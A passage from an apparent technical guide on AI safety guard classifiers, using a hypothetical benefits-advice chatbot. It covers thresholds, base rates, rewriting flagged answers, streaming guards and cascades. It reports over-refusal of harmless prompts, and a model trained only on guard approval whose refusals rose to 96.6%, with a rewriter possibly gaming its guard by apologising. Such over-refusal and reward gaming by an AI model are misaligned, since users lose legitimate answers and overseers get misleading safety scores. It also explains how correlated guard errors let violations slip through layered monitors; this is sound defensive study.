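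The comparison reports recall separately from *specificity*, the share of safe texts that a guard lets through. (A specificity of 99% is a false-positive rate of 1%.) Two guards with the same F1 can make different mistakes, one missing harmful texts and the other blocking harmless ones (over-refusal). Artificial Analysis recommends prioritizing recall for uses such as clinical tools and specificity for consumer chat or creative tools.

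Lek and colleagues tested guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito", and their results show the size of the trade-off. The largest ShieldGemma model let 98% of these prompts through, but its average F1 on the other test sets was only 36% because it rarely flagged anything at a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard had an average F1 of 85% but let through only 77% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 78% and let through 95%.

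To measure latency, Artificial Analysis timed 450 prompts per guard after 20 warm-up requests. It ran most guards on its own powerful processors but reached OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so that service's time isn't directly comparable. Because it sent requests one at a time, the results don't show how a guard performs with hundreds of users at once.

The larger limitation here is that Artificial Analysis scored only prompts. If a guard's template had a field for the main model's answer, that field was left empty. The rankings are therefore evidence about input guards, and a team choosing an output guard would do better to apply the same method to its own model's answers.

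### Why public scores don't carry over

A public test set measures how closely a guard follows the labellers' policy. Qwen3Guard's policy covers violence, crime, sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods and copyright, but not personal advice. If the assistant tells a claimant to drop her housing claim, "safe" is the correct verdict under that policy. Even an error-free Qwen3Guard would therefore miss almost all of the assistant's 50 daily breaches.

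ExpGuard's training data includes the category "Unqualified Professional Advice", and one of NVIDIA's guards has "Unauthorized Advice". Neither label clearly distinguishes explaining a rule from telling someone what to do, which is the only distinction the team cares about. ExpGuard also returns only safe or unsafe, so the team could not isolate the advice category.

Even for conventional harms, guards and test sets follow different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that WildGuard fits the Aegis labels well but flags far too much on OpenAI's moderation set. The mismatch was larger for prompts than for answers. Qwen3Guard's developers suggest that some labellers let borderline questions through because they assume the main model will answer them safely, while others would block them.

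A guard's performance also depends on the type of text. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an average F1 of 58.0% on the public sets of answers that Choi and colleagues used, but 9.3% on their specialised set. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 33.4% to 0.6%.

Results can differ widely even on test sets with the same name. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 42.5% on SafeRLHF in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and 87.6% in Lek and colleagues' paper. Lek and colleagues kept only questions that came with both a safe and an unsafe answer, then sampled 1,000 question–answer pairs from those, which may account for some of the gap. The 45-point gap is far larger than the difference between any two good guards in the table above. NVIDIA tells users of one of its newer guards to do additional testing on data from their own use case.

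Public scores are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because a guard that does badly everywhere is unlikely to do well on benefits advice. To choose from the shortlist, the team has to run each candidate on answers from the team's own system.

### Setting the threshold

The most practical way to set a threshold is to decide what share of acceptable answers the guard may flag, then measure how many violations it catches at that threshold. The threshold with the best F1 changes with the share of bad answers in the traffic, but the false-positive rate depends only on acceptable answers, and a live service produces thousands of those a day.

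The team starts by collecting answers from the main model it runs, because a guard may give higher or lower scores to another model's style. (Resetting the threshold when the main model changes is a separate job.) The team scores every answer with the guard, and people then read the few hundred with the highest scores and remove any that break the policy. They can leave the rest unread because only the highest scores affect the threshold. This review is easy to skip, but skipping it sets the threshold too high. Among the assistant's 10,000 daily answers, for example, the 100 with the highest scores might include 45 real violations. If the team set the threshold to flag the top 1% of this unreviewed traffic, it would flag only 55 acceptable answers, about half the number it intended, and would catch fewer violations than it could.

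Next, the team chooses a target false-positive rate, say 1%, which means about 100 wrongly flagged answers a day. It then sets the threshold at the score that 99% of acceptable answers stay below. With 5,000 acceptable answers, the team sorts them by score and places the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores.

The sample must be large enough to estimate the false-positive rate accurately. With 5,000 answers, the true rate will probably be between 0.7% and 1.3%. With 500, five answers determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be from 0.3% to 2%.

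Finally, the team measures recall on labelled violations, which are much harder to find. At 50 violations a day, 200 take four days to appear, and someone has to find them among 40,000 answers. If the guard catches 45 out of 50, its true recall could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If it catches 180 out of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 93%.

The violations used to measure recall should include ones the guard missed, because recall would look close to perfect on a set drawn only from flagged answers. To find missed violations, people need to read a random sample of passed answers, and user complaints are another source. The team can also write violations by hand, but these tend to be more blatant than real ones, so it should report recall on them separately.

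The same procedure gives a fair way to compare candidates, because it holds the false-positive rate constant. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Guard | Threshold for a 1% false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Public guard as downloaded | 0.97 | 20% |
| The assistant's existing classifier | 0.74 | 78% |
| The same classifier, retrained on more of the assistant's answers | 0.60 | 90% |

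Thresholds can't be compared across guards, since a score of 0.97 from one may be weaker evidence of a violation than 0.60 from another. The existing classifier catches 90% of violations at a false-positive rate of 2%. Raising its threshold to halve that rate lowers recall to 78%. Retraining the classifier achieves the 1% rate without that loss of recall, so the team chooses the retrained version.

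### How precision depends on the base rate

At 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the assistant's new classifier catches 45 of the 50 bad answers each day. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 acceptable ones. Its precision is therefore 45 out of about 145, or 31%, compared with 18% at the old false-positive rate of 2%.

The general formula is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the *base rate*, the share of all texts that break the policy. The next table keeps the same guard, with the same recall and false-positive rate, and changes only the number of bad texts in 10,000. The figures are worked out from the formula, and the last two rows use the approximate share of unsafe prompts in two public test sets:

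| Setting | Bad texts | Bad texts caught | Good texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service with a tenth of the breaches | 5 | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% |
| The benefits assistant | 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| ToxicChat (about 7% toxic) | 700 | 630 | 93 | 87% |
| XSTest (200 of 450 unsafe) | 4,444 | 4,000 | 56 | 99% |

Precision and F1 therefore depend on the mix of texts. To reach 90% precision on the benefits assistant at the same recall, the classifier could flag only 5 good answers a day, a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

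The base rate can also change after launch. Suppose the team improves the main model's instructions, and bad answers fall from 50 a day to 10. The guard now catches 9 of them and still flags about 100 good answers, so its precision falls from 31% to 8%. Precision fell because the main model improved, but a team that tracks only precision would conclude that the guard had got worse. Recall and the false-positive rate, measured separately on labelled answers, would be unchanged.

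## Blocking, redacting or rewriting a flagged answer

At its new setting, the benefits assistant's classifier flags about 145 answers a day, of which about 100 are acceptable. The software can block a flagged answer, delete part of it, have the main model generate a new one, pass it to a rewriter, send the question to another model or refer the case to a person. The chosen action applies to every flagged answer, so it has to be tolerable when the flag is wrong.

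Take the claimant whose working hours have fallen and who asks whether to drop her housing claim. Suppose the main model's full reply was this (the benefit rules are invented too):

> You should drop your housing claim and apply for the single allowance. It can cover rent if you work under 16 hours a week and have less than £6,000 in savings. Your housing payments stop on the day you withdraw the claim, and a new claim takes about five weeks.

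Only the first sentence breaks the policy. The rest explains published rules, including the one she most needs to know, that dropping the claim could leave her without money for five weeks. The possible actions compare as follows, if the main model takes 6 seconds to answer and the rewriter takes 2 (invented figures):

| Action | Extra wait | What the claimant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Block | None | A standard message |
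| Redact | Well under a second | The answer with a piece missing |
| Regenerate | About 6 seconds | A new answer from the same model |
| Rewrite | About 2 seconds | An edited version of the answer |
| Route to another model | 3 to 10 seconds | A new answer, perhaps in a different style |
| Send to a person | Minutes to days | A holding message, then a reply |

### Blocking and redacting

Blocking is fast and can't introduce a new error, because someone wrote and checked the standard message in advance. But it withholds information. The claimant would not learn about the five-week gap, and about 100 people a day would lose an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

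*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a model can produce any finite text, and no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy, then a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not strictly apply to a real service, which limits the length of its answers and so has a finite number of possible texts. The assistant's 100 lost answers come from an imperfect classifier, which the team can improve. But the paper also warns that withholding permissible information can create risk, and that applies to any service people rely on for money.

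A better message reduces the loss. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that refuses out-of-scope questions, then searches for related material it can discuss and offers rephrased questions as buttons. The claimant might see "How do working hours affect housing payments?" and get most of what she needed with one click. Some GOV.UK Chat users had a similar problem, receiving no answer because of how they had phrased a question, so the service asked them to clarify. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

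Redaction works well for personal data. If an answer repeats a card number, the software can replace the digits with "[card number removed]" and leave the sentence readable. But the software has to locate the text to remove, and a classifier only scores the answer as a whole.

One way to find the offending part is to hide one piece of the text at a time and score what remains. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, define a span's contribution as the fall in the guard's evidence for a violation when the span is hidden. Lek and colleagues do the same with single tokens and then replace the ones that matter most, though they tested this on users' prompts, not on answers. For the claimant's answer, three extra runs of the classifier might give these scores (invented figures):

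| Text scored | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.83 |
| Without the first sentence | 0.09 |
| Without the second sentence | 0.84 |
| Without the third sentence | 0.86 |

The first sentence is clearly the cause. But if the software deletes it, the answer begins "It can cover rent if you work under 16 hours a week", and the claimant may think "it" means her current housing claim. Deleting only the words "You should" is worse, because that leaves an order to drop the claim.

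### Asking a model again, or asking a person

To regenerate, the software returns the question and the rejected answer to the main model with the reason for the flag, for example "This tells the claimant what to do. Explain the rules without recommending a choice." The main model still has the guidance pages, so it can write a complete answer:

> I can't say whether you should drop your claim. The single allowance can cover rent for people who work under 16 hours a week and have less than £6,000 in savings. Housing payments stop on the day you withdraw a claim, and a new claim takes about five weeks. An adviser can go through your options with you.

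This is a good result, but it requires generating a second full answer. GOV.UK Chat already takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and Government Digital Service testers were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. The main model may also repeat the mistake in new words, since it is answering the same question again, or overcorrect and reply that it can't discuss housing claims at all.

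Routing the question to another model helps if the main model keeps making the same kind of mistake. The fallback is usually a more cautious model, or one that follows instructions better but costs too much to use for every question. The team set the classifier's threshold on the main model's answers, and the fallback may phrase advice differently, so the team has to test its guards on both models' text and repeat the tests when either model changes. If a different company runs the fallback, that company also receives the claimant's question, which the service's privacy terms may not allow.

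A human reviewer can judge a flagged answer best but is by far the slowest option. If each answer takes 4 minutes to review, 145 flagged answers a day would take almost 10 hours (invented figures). Because about two-thirds of them are fine, a tired reviewer may start approving everything. It makes more sense to send reviewers only the answers that the software fails to repair. Claimants may also want to talk to a person who can see their personal information, as some GOV.UK Chat users did. The service doesn't offer this, though the team plans to hand users over to departmental staff in the longer term.

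An operator can also choose the action based on the severity of the violation. The university assistant corrects minor violations automatically and rejects answers with major ones. The operator of the benefits assistant might redact a repeated account number, rewrite a sentence of advice, and block an answer that encourages fraud.

### Models trained to correct another model's answer

A rewriter starts from the existing answer, so it has less to do than a model that answers from scratch. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, showed that this makes a small model useful for correcting a much larger one. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions from several open models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles and left good ones unchanged. Each training example consists of a question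 x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c, and training minimises the average of

−log P(y_c | y_o, x)

so the rewriter learns to give the corrected answer a high probability when it sees the question and the original. Before this, Ji and colleagues trained the rewriter on examples where the "correction" was an exact copy. This taught it to leave text alone by default, which would suit the benefits assistant, where most flagged answers need no change.

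They trained versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each on the answers of 11 main models without retraining it for any of them. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the corrected answer with the original, and the score was

(wins − losses) / all comparisons

A score of 24% does not mean that the rewriter fixed 24% of bad answers. It could mean that the corrected version won 40% of comparisons, lost 16% and tied the rest. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter version, averaged over two sets of safety questions:

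| Main model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 59% | 37% |
| Claude 2 | 36% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 9% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 3% | −1% |
| Average of all 11 | 24% | 22% |

The rewriter improved answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2 although its training set contained no original answers from either, so it also works on unfamiliar models. The size of the improvement varies widely. Harmlessness improved most for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and barely for Llama2-70B-Chat, which was already cautious. The paper's summary gives a much higher average gain in helpfulness, 68.9%, but that figure matches the results on empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries rather than those on the safety questions.

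The scoring also favours the rewriter somewhat. GPT-4 wrote some of the corrections in the training data and then served as a judge, with instructions to declare ties sparingly. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, correcting GPT-4's answers lowered their score by 1.2%, but correction raised the average over all models by 4.0%. TruthfulQA covers general knowledge, so it can't show whether a rewriter would keep the savings limit in a benefits answer.

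Ji and colleagues also compared their rewriter with asking the main model to criticise and revise its own answer. For GPT-4, self-critique improved harmlessness less than the rewriter did (15% against 27%) but improved helpfulness more (27% against 17%). For Beaver-7B, a smaller model, self-critique made answers more harmful. The instructions to revise were general, so an operator might get better results from regeneration by telling the main model exactly which rule it broke.

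### Giving the rewriter a reason

Aligner gets no information about what is wrong with an answer, so it has to find the fault itself. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) presents Wildflare GuardRail, a pipeline in which the detector explains the fault and a second model uses the explanation to fix it. The faults are hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the source material or have no basis in it. Both models are versions of Fox-1, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters.

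The training data came from HaluEval, a public collection of questions, source texts, correct answers and hallucinated answers. HaluEval contains no explanations, so GPT-4 wrote them for the detector's training. In one example, the source text gives 1962 as the year the Rolling Stones formed, and the answer gives 1988. The detector reports the contradiction. The repair model then receives the question, the source, the wrong answer and the explanation, and returns 1962.

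The detector classified 78% of its test examples correctly. In a test on 100 records, the repair model fixed 80.7% of hallucinated answers, as judged by a separate hallucination detector from the company Vectara. That figure is probably a share of only the answers that Vectara's model had found faulty, since 80.7% of 100 isn't a whole number. With so few cases, the true rate could be 8 or 10 points higher or lower. The whole pipeline would fix a smaller share, because hallucinations that the pipeline's own detector misses never reach the repair model.

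For simpler faults, Han and colleagues use code instead of a model. One program finds web addresses in an answer with a regular expression, looks each one up in Google's list of dangerous sites, tests whether the page loads and puts a warning at the top of the answer. It took 1.06 seconds per answer, compared with at least 9 seconds for the language models they tried. The paper's summary gives its accuracy on malicious addresses as 100%, but in the results it scored 100% for finding addresses and 83% for identifying which were unsafe. The best language model scored 54% for identifying unsafe addresses.

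PolicyMem gives the rewriter the broken policy rather than an explanation of the fault. It stores each policy twice, as a written description and as a set of directions in a separate space that the guard learns in training. The guard converts its hidden states for a question and answer into a vector of length 1 in that space. It then scores each policy from 0 to 1 by how much of the vector lies along that policy's directions. If the answer fails, the software sends the descriptions of the highest-scoring policies to the rewriter. The same guard checks the new text, and if it fails again, the policies that still score highest guide the next attempt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the software returns a refusal.

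Bei and colleagues also use this guard to choose the rewriter's training examples from the rewriter's own drafts. This avoids using a larger model to write corrections, but it also rewards drafts with violations the guard can't recognise. Training a rewriter only to pass a guard also gives it an incentive to replace every answer with an apology. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar problem in a main model trained with Qwen3Guard's approval as the only reward. The share of answers that a separate judge rated safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the share of requests the model refused rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the developers added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and 86.5% of answers were safe.

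### How a rewrite goes wrong

A good rewrite of the claimant's answer would be:

> People who work under 16 hours a week and have less than £6,000 in savings can apply for the single allowance, which can cover rent. Housing payments stop on the day a claim is withdrawn, and a new claim takes about five weeks. An adviser can look at your circumstances.

It keeps every fact and drops the recommendation. But a rewriter could just as easily produce one of these sentences (invented, as are the scores):

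| Sentence in the rewrite | Fault | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| "People who work under 16 hours a week can apply for the single allowance." | The savings limit is missing | 0.07 |
| "Housing payments continue until the new claim is decided, about five weeks later." | False, since they stop at once | 0.09 |
| "Most people in your position are better off on the single allowance." | Still advice, in other words | 0.48 |

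All three score below 0.60, so a re-check with the same classifier would pass them. This rewriter could easily introduce the first fault, because "if you have less than £6,000" is addressed to the claimant and looks a little like personal advice. The second is more likely if the rewriter is given only the answer and not the guidance behind it. Both faults are arguably worse than the original violation, because the claimant has no reason to doubt a plain statement of the rules.

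The second check therefore has to cover damage caused by the rewrite as well as the original violation. A rule that compares the numbers in the two versions would detect that £6,000 is missing. An LLM judge given the guidance, the original answer and the rewrite can check for false statements and for advice that the classifier missed. Because only 145 answers a day are flagged, the service can use a slower and better judge here than it could for all 10,000.

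*POaaS* (2026) describes similar checks in a system that edits users' prompts. The system rejects a paraphrase that changes the meaning, drops a constraint or adds a fact, and rejects any edit more than twice as long as the original. It also removes remarks such as "Here is the rewrite", which models often add and which would puzzle a claimant. If every edit fails, it uses the original prompt. A rewriter for flagged answers must not fall back to the original, which broke the policy, and should send the standard message instead.

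### Limiting the retries

When a rewrite fails the second check, the software can try again, but each attempt takes time and gives a bad rewrite another chance to slip through. Suppose that 60% of rewrites are good and pass, 5% are bad but pass anyway, and the check rejects the other 35%. For 1,000 flagged answers, the results would be (invented figures):

| Most attempts allowed | Good rewrites sent | Bad rewrites sent | Standard message | Longest wait |
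|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 50 | 350 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 810 | 68 | 122 | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 883 | 74 | 43 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 918 | 77 | 5 | 10 seconds |

The second attempt accounts for most of the improvement. The table also overstates the benefit of later attempts, because it gives every attempt the same chance of success. An answer that has failed twice is probably a hard one and will tend to fail again. Two attempts would be a sensible limit for the benefits assistant. About 18 of its 145 flagged answers a day would then end in the standard message, which a person could follow up in a little over an hour.

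### Checking an answer while the model writes it

In the example so far, the claimant sees nothing until the checks finish. If the assistant streamed its answers, showing each word as the model writes it, a guard that waits for the full answer would act too late. The Government Digital Service found that users liked streaming, but it would have to redesign some of GOV.UK Chat's guardrails to offer it.

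An ordinary guard can check an answer as it is generated by rereading it at intervals, but this is wasteful because each check processes the earlier text again. If the guard checks a 320-token answer every 32 tokens, it reads 32 tokens, then 64, then 96, and so on up to 320, for a total of 1,760.

Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that reads each token once, as it arrives. For each token, the guard computes a hidden state that reflects the whole text so far, and a small added network turns that state into probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe. The hidden state belongs to the guard, so the operator needs no access to the main model's internals. The software acts only if the guard labels two tokens in a row controversial or unsafe, so that one odd score doesn't stop an answer.

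Training such a guard requires labels that mark where an answer turns bad, and human annotators rarely agree on the exact token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method. For each token in a bad answer, several language models continue the text from that token, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard classifies the continuations. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, an LLM judge checks whether the text up to that token, without any continuation, is already unsafe. The method labels the first token that meets both conditions, and every token after it, as bad.

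Streaming lowers F1 by about two points on average. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter version falls from 83.9% to 81.1%, and the 4-billion one from 83.7% to 81.8%. The smallest version falls much more on multilingual prompts, from 74.8% to 64.4%. The developers had people mark the sentence in which each of 813 answers became unsafe or controversial, and the guard first flagged the answer in that sentence about 86% of the time. In 569 answers that included the model's visible reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected the problem within 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

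Even when a guard flags the right sentence, the user may already have read half of it. ChatGPT's name filter deleted text already on the screen, which looked odd. A buffer prevents this by holding back the newest text until the guard has processed a little more of the answer. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, a 40-token buffer delays the answer by 0.8 seconds.

Qwen3Guard's developers tested a 40-token buffer as part of a method called CARE. It deletes the unsafe text, steers the main model and has it continue from where the deleted text began, with at most five retries. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to WildGuard. The judges' final scores differ by 10 points, which is a reason to measure any repair with more than one judge. The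 wait averaged 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the model reasoned first.

Rewriting can also happen during streaming. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as soon as the main model finishes it, then has the main model continue from the corrected version. The rewriter's training data were sentences written by Alpaca, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and revised by GPT-4 and two large open models. A 2-billion-parameter rewriter improved the harmlessness of Llama2-70B-chat by up to 36.0%. Helpfulness also rose at first but declined after many rounds of correction because the answers became too long. An operator that rents its main model can use this method only if the vendor lets it supply the start of an answer.

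A streaming guard can't take account of text the main model hasn't written yet. Suppose an answer begins "You should drop your claim" and continues "is what some websites say, but the rules depend on your savings." A guard that reads the first five words would reasonably flag them, although the finished sentence is acceptable. A buffer that holds whole sentences would avoid this mistake, but it wouldn't help if the correction came in the next paragraph. The benefits assistant's answers are a few sentences long, so its team loses little by waiting for the whole answer.

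## Linking several guards into one pipeline

An operator with several guards has to decide which run in parallel and which wait for another's result. Guards form a *chain* when one uses another's output. The arrangement determines how the guards' mistakes combine, so two services with identical guards can have very different operating points.

### Parallel guards

In the simplest arrangement, all the guards check the finished answer at the same time, and the software withholds the answer if any guard flags it. Because each guard receives only the answer, an operator can retrain or remove one without changing the input to the others.

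The answer has to wait for the slowest guard. If each of three guards independently takes more than two seconds on 5% of answers, about 14% of answers wait more than two seconds.

False positives also build up. Suppose each of three guards wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, and their errors are independent. An acceptable answer reaches the user only if all three pass it, so the share wrongly flagged is

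1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

For the benefits assistant, that is about 296 good answers a day, compared with about 100 for a single guard. The rate would stay at 1% if the three guards always flagged the same good answers, and would be exactly 3% if they never flagged the same one. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, and adding up the individual rates gives a good estimate.

Adding guards improves recall on a rule only if they enforce that same rule. If one guard covers personal data, one personal advice and one tone, the tone guard won't catch the personal data or advice that the other two miss. If all three look for personal advice and each independently misses 10% of it, together they miss only 0.1%. The assistant would then let through one bad answer every 20 days, instead of 5 a day with a single guard.

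Independence is much harder to justify here, because an answer that hides its advice well is difficult for every guard. For two guards with miss rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that applies to the share of bad texts that both miss:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two guards' errors. If each guard misses 10% of bad texts, the share that gets past both is 1% when ρ = 0, 4.6% when ρ = 0.4, and 10% when ρ = 1, in which case the second guard adds nothing.

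Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different guards miss the same cases. The guards check actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database, and the test set contained 560 actions that a guard should block. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of them. If the judges' errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 regular expressions missed 13.4% on its own. The regular expressions and one of the judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

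The result favours combining different kinds of guard, but it has limits. Yang tested actions, not chat answers, and found no clear correlation between the patterns and the judges, but could not establish that they were independent. On a separate set of actions, from a field the patterns did not cover, they missed 53%. The benefits assistant could sensibly pair a pattern with a judge for account numbers, because the two detect them in different ways. The same pairing would do little for personal advice, which patterns hardly catch.

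Using judges from two vendors may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, but also when each model is more accurate. In Yang's tests, judges from different vendors had no clear advantage over judges from the same vendor once pairs with poorly documented test conditions were excluded.

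A guard's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a pipeline. When Yang extended the patterns to cover cloud services, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but any three of the judges together had already caught every action that the new patterns added. A more useful test is to collect the bad answers that the current guards let through and count how many the new guard flags.

The team also has to test the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests of seven safeguards that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt, so the next one may receive text that wasn't in its separate test.

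### A cheap filter before an expensive judge

In a *cascade*, a lightweight guard checks every answer and passes only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive guard, which makes the decision. The second guard never receives an answer that the first classifies as safe, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the first guard's.

Suppose the filter has 95% recall and the judge behind it has 90%. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches

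0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

of violations, which is less than the judge would catch alone. In return, the judge has far fewer answers to read, and an acceptable answer is withheld only if both guards flag it. Suppose the filter flags 10% of good answers and the judge flags 2%. The results for one day might be as follows (invented figures):

| Arrangement | Answers the judge reads | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged |
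|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 45 | 199 |
| Cascade, independent errors | About 1,040 | 43 | 20 |
| Cascade, errors overlap completely | About 1,040 | 45 | 199 |

In the last row, the filter misses only violations that the judge would also have missed, so it doesn't lower recall. The filter also sends the judge every good answer that the judge would wrongly flag, so the cascade makes exactly the same decisions as the judge alone, with about a tenth of the judge's work.

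Correlated errors therefore lower both recall and the number of good answers flagged when guards run in parallel, but raise both in a cascade. A real cascade probably falls between the last two rows, because a filter and a judge tend to flag the same good answers. To find out where, the team has to measure the judge on the answers the filter sends it, since the judge's results on ordinary traffic do not apply to those answers.

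The filter's threshold should be low, because a false positive only means that the judge checks the answer too, while a violation the filter misses never reaches the judge. Raising the filter's recall to 99% would bring the cascade's recall to 89.1%, even if the filter then sent twice as many answers to the judge.

The two guards can look for different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that only decides whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which category of biological threat the answer falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. Topic is easier to recognise than danger, so the first guard can be a small model. A topic filter would be useless for the benefits assistant, because nearly all its answers are about benefits.

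A first stage can also make the easy decisions itself. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes GuardChain, which screens users' prompts with patterns, then with a small classifier on a CPU, and finally with a larger model on a GPU. Each of the first two stages can block a prompt, allow it or send it to the next stage. The small classifier forwards only prompts that score within 0.15 of its threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it handles scores below 0.35 or above 0.65 on its own. Narrowing this range reduces calls to the larger model but lets more harmful prompts through.

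This saves more computation than a filter that can only escalate, but it makes the small classifier's confident mistakes final. It also relies on the classifier giving middling scores to cases that are difficult for it. Liu and colleagues' calibration tests showed that many guards built on language models don't do this, so almost nothing would fall within the band.

### A cascade at Anthropic

Anthropic's guards against help with weapons of mass destruction show how much a cascade can save. The average cost of checking one answer is

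c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of answers that the first stage sends on. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and about 77% of it comes from the first stage.

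This cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single combined guard it replaced. A newer second-stage model and other technical improvements account for a factor of 3 of that reduction, and the cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Since most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues replaced that stage with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe sends on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

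final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier therefore doesn't simply overrule the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. They tested this on conversations about weapons, so it may not hold for personal advice.

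In a silent test on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have stopped 5.5% of queries, more than 100 times as many. Anthropic's older pair of guards had refused 0.073%.

The new system used 3.5% as much computation as the older guards, compared with 27.8% for the first cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4.0. An operator that rents its main model can copy the general design, but usually has to use a small text classifier as the first stage, which takes more computation.

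### When a category steers a rewriter

In the benefits assistant's third arrangement, flagged answers go to a rewriter. Suppose the classifier also returned a category, which the software used to choose the rewriter's instruction. For "personal data", the instruction might be to remove identifying details and keep the rest. For "personal advice", it might be to explain the rules without recommending a choice. The rewriter's text would then depend on both the answer and the category, and the re-check would depend on that text, so a mistake at any stage would affect every later stage.

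The classifier should return every category that applies to an answer. If it returns only "personal data" for "You should close the claim linked to account 4417 2203", the rewriter removes the account number and leaves the advice. The re-check should also test for all the categories, not only the one that caused the rewrite.

Even fairly good stages lose a lot between them. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of the 50 bad answers, assigns the right category to 90% of those, and the rewriter fixes 80% of the answers that arrive with the right category. If a wrong category always leaves the violation in place, then

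50 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 32

answers are repaired (all figures invented). The classifier misses 5 answers outright, and the other 13 still break the policy after the rewrite, so only the re-check can keep them from users.

If the re-check catches 90% of these 13, about 1 gets through, and users see 6 bad answers a day in total. But a re-check that uses only the same classifier may pass advice that the rewriter has merely reworded. If it catches only half of the 13, users see 11 or 12 bad answers a day, compared with 5 if every flagged answer were blocked. Correlated errors do the most harm at this step, which is another reason to add an LLM judge to the re-check.

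The category is also a problem for the roughly 100 acceptable answers that the classifier flags each day, because any category attached to them is wrong. An instruction to remove personal advice, for example, can lead the rewriter to cut something that should stay. The instruction should therefore allow the rewriter to return the answer unchanged. Because the re-check would then score the same text, it would flag many of these answers again unless a judge can overrule the classifier.

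### How GOV.UK Chat arranged its guards

GOV.UK Chat combines several of these arrangements. Any of its checks, from the pattern checks on the question to the LLM call on the answer, can stop the process, so their false positives add up much as they do with parallel guards.

In GOV.UK Chat, the step that sorts questions by purpose is the closest equivalent to a category that directs a rewriter. According to the Government Digital Service, the LLM chooses from a fixed set of response strategies instead of following a fixed decision path. If it misclassifies a factual question as a request for advice, the user doesn't get the factual answer, and the output guard can't correct the mistake.

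*Output guardrails* describes three designs that the team considered for the output guard in July 2024. The first was to make a separate LLM call for each rule. This would be transparent and would let the team choose a different model for each rule, but it would cost more, take longer and use more of the calls the provider allowed. The second was to put all the rules into one prompt and make a single call. This would be cheaper and faster but less transparent, and the complexity of the prompt might make it fail. The third was to fine-tune a model on synthetic questions and answers. The team expected this to be accurate, but it would need a large training set and retraining.

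The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. It reported good accuracy in tests, and lower cost and delay than with multiple calls, but the decision record gives no figures. The team had done preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but did not take it further, and acknowledged that it would therefore have no evidence-based comparison with the other designs.

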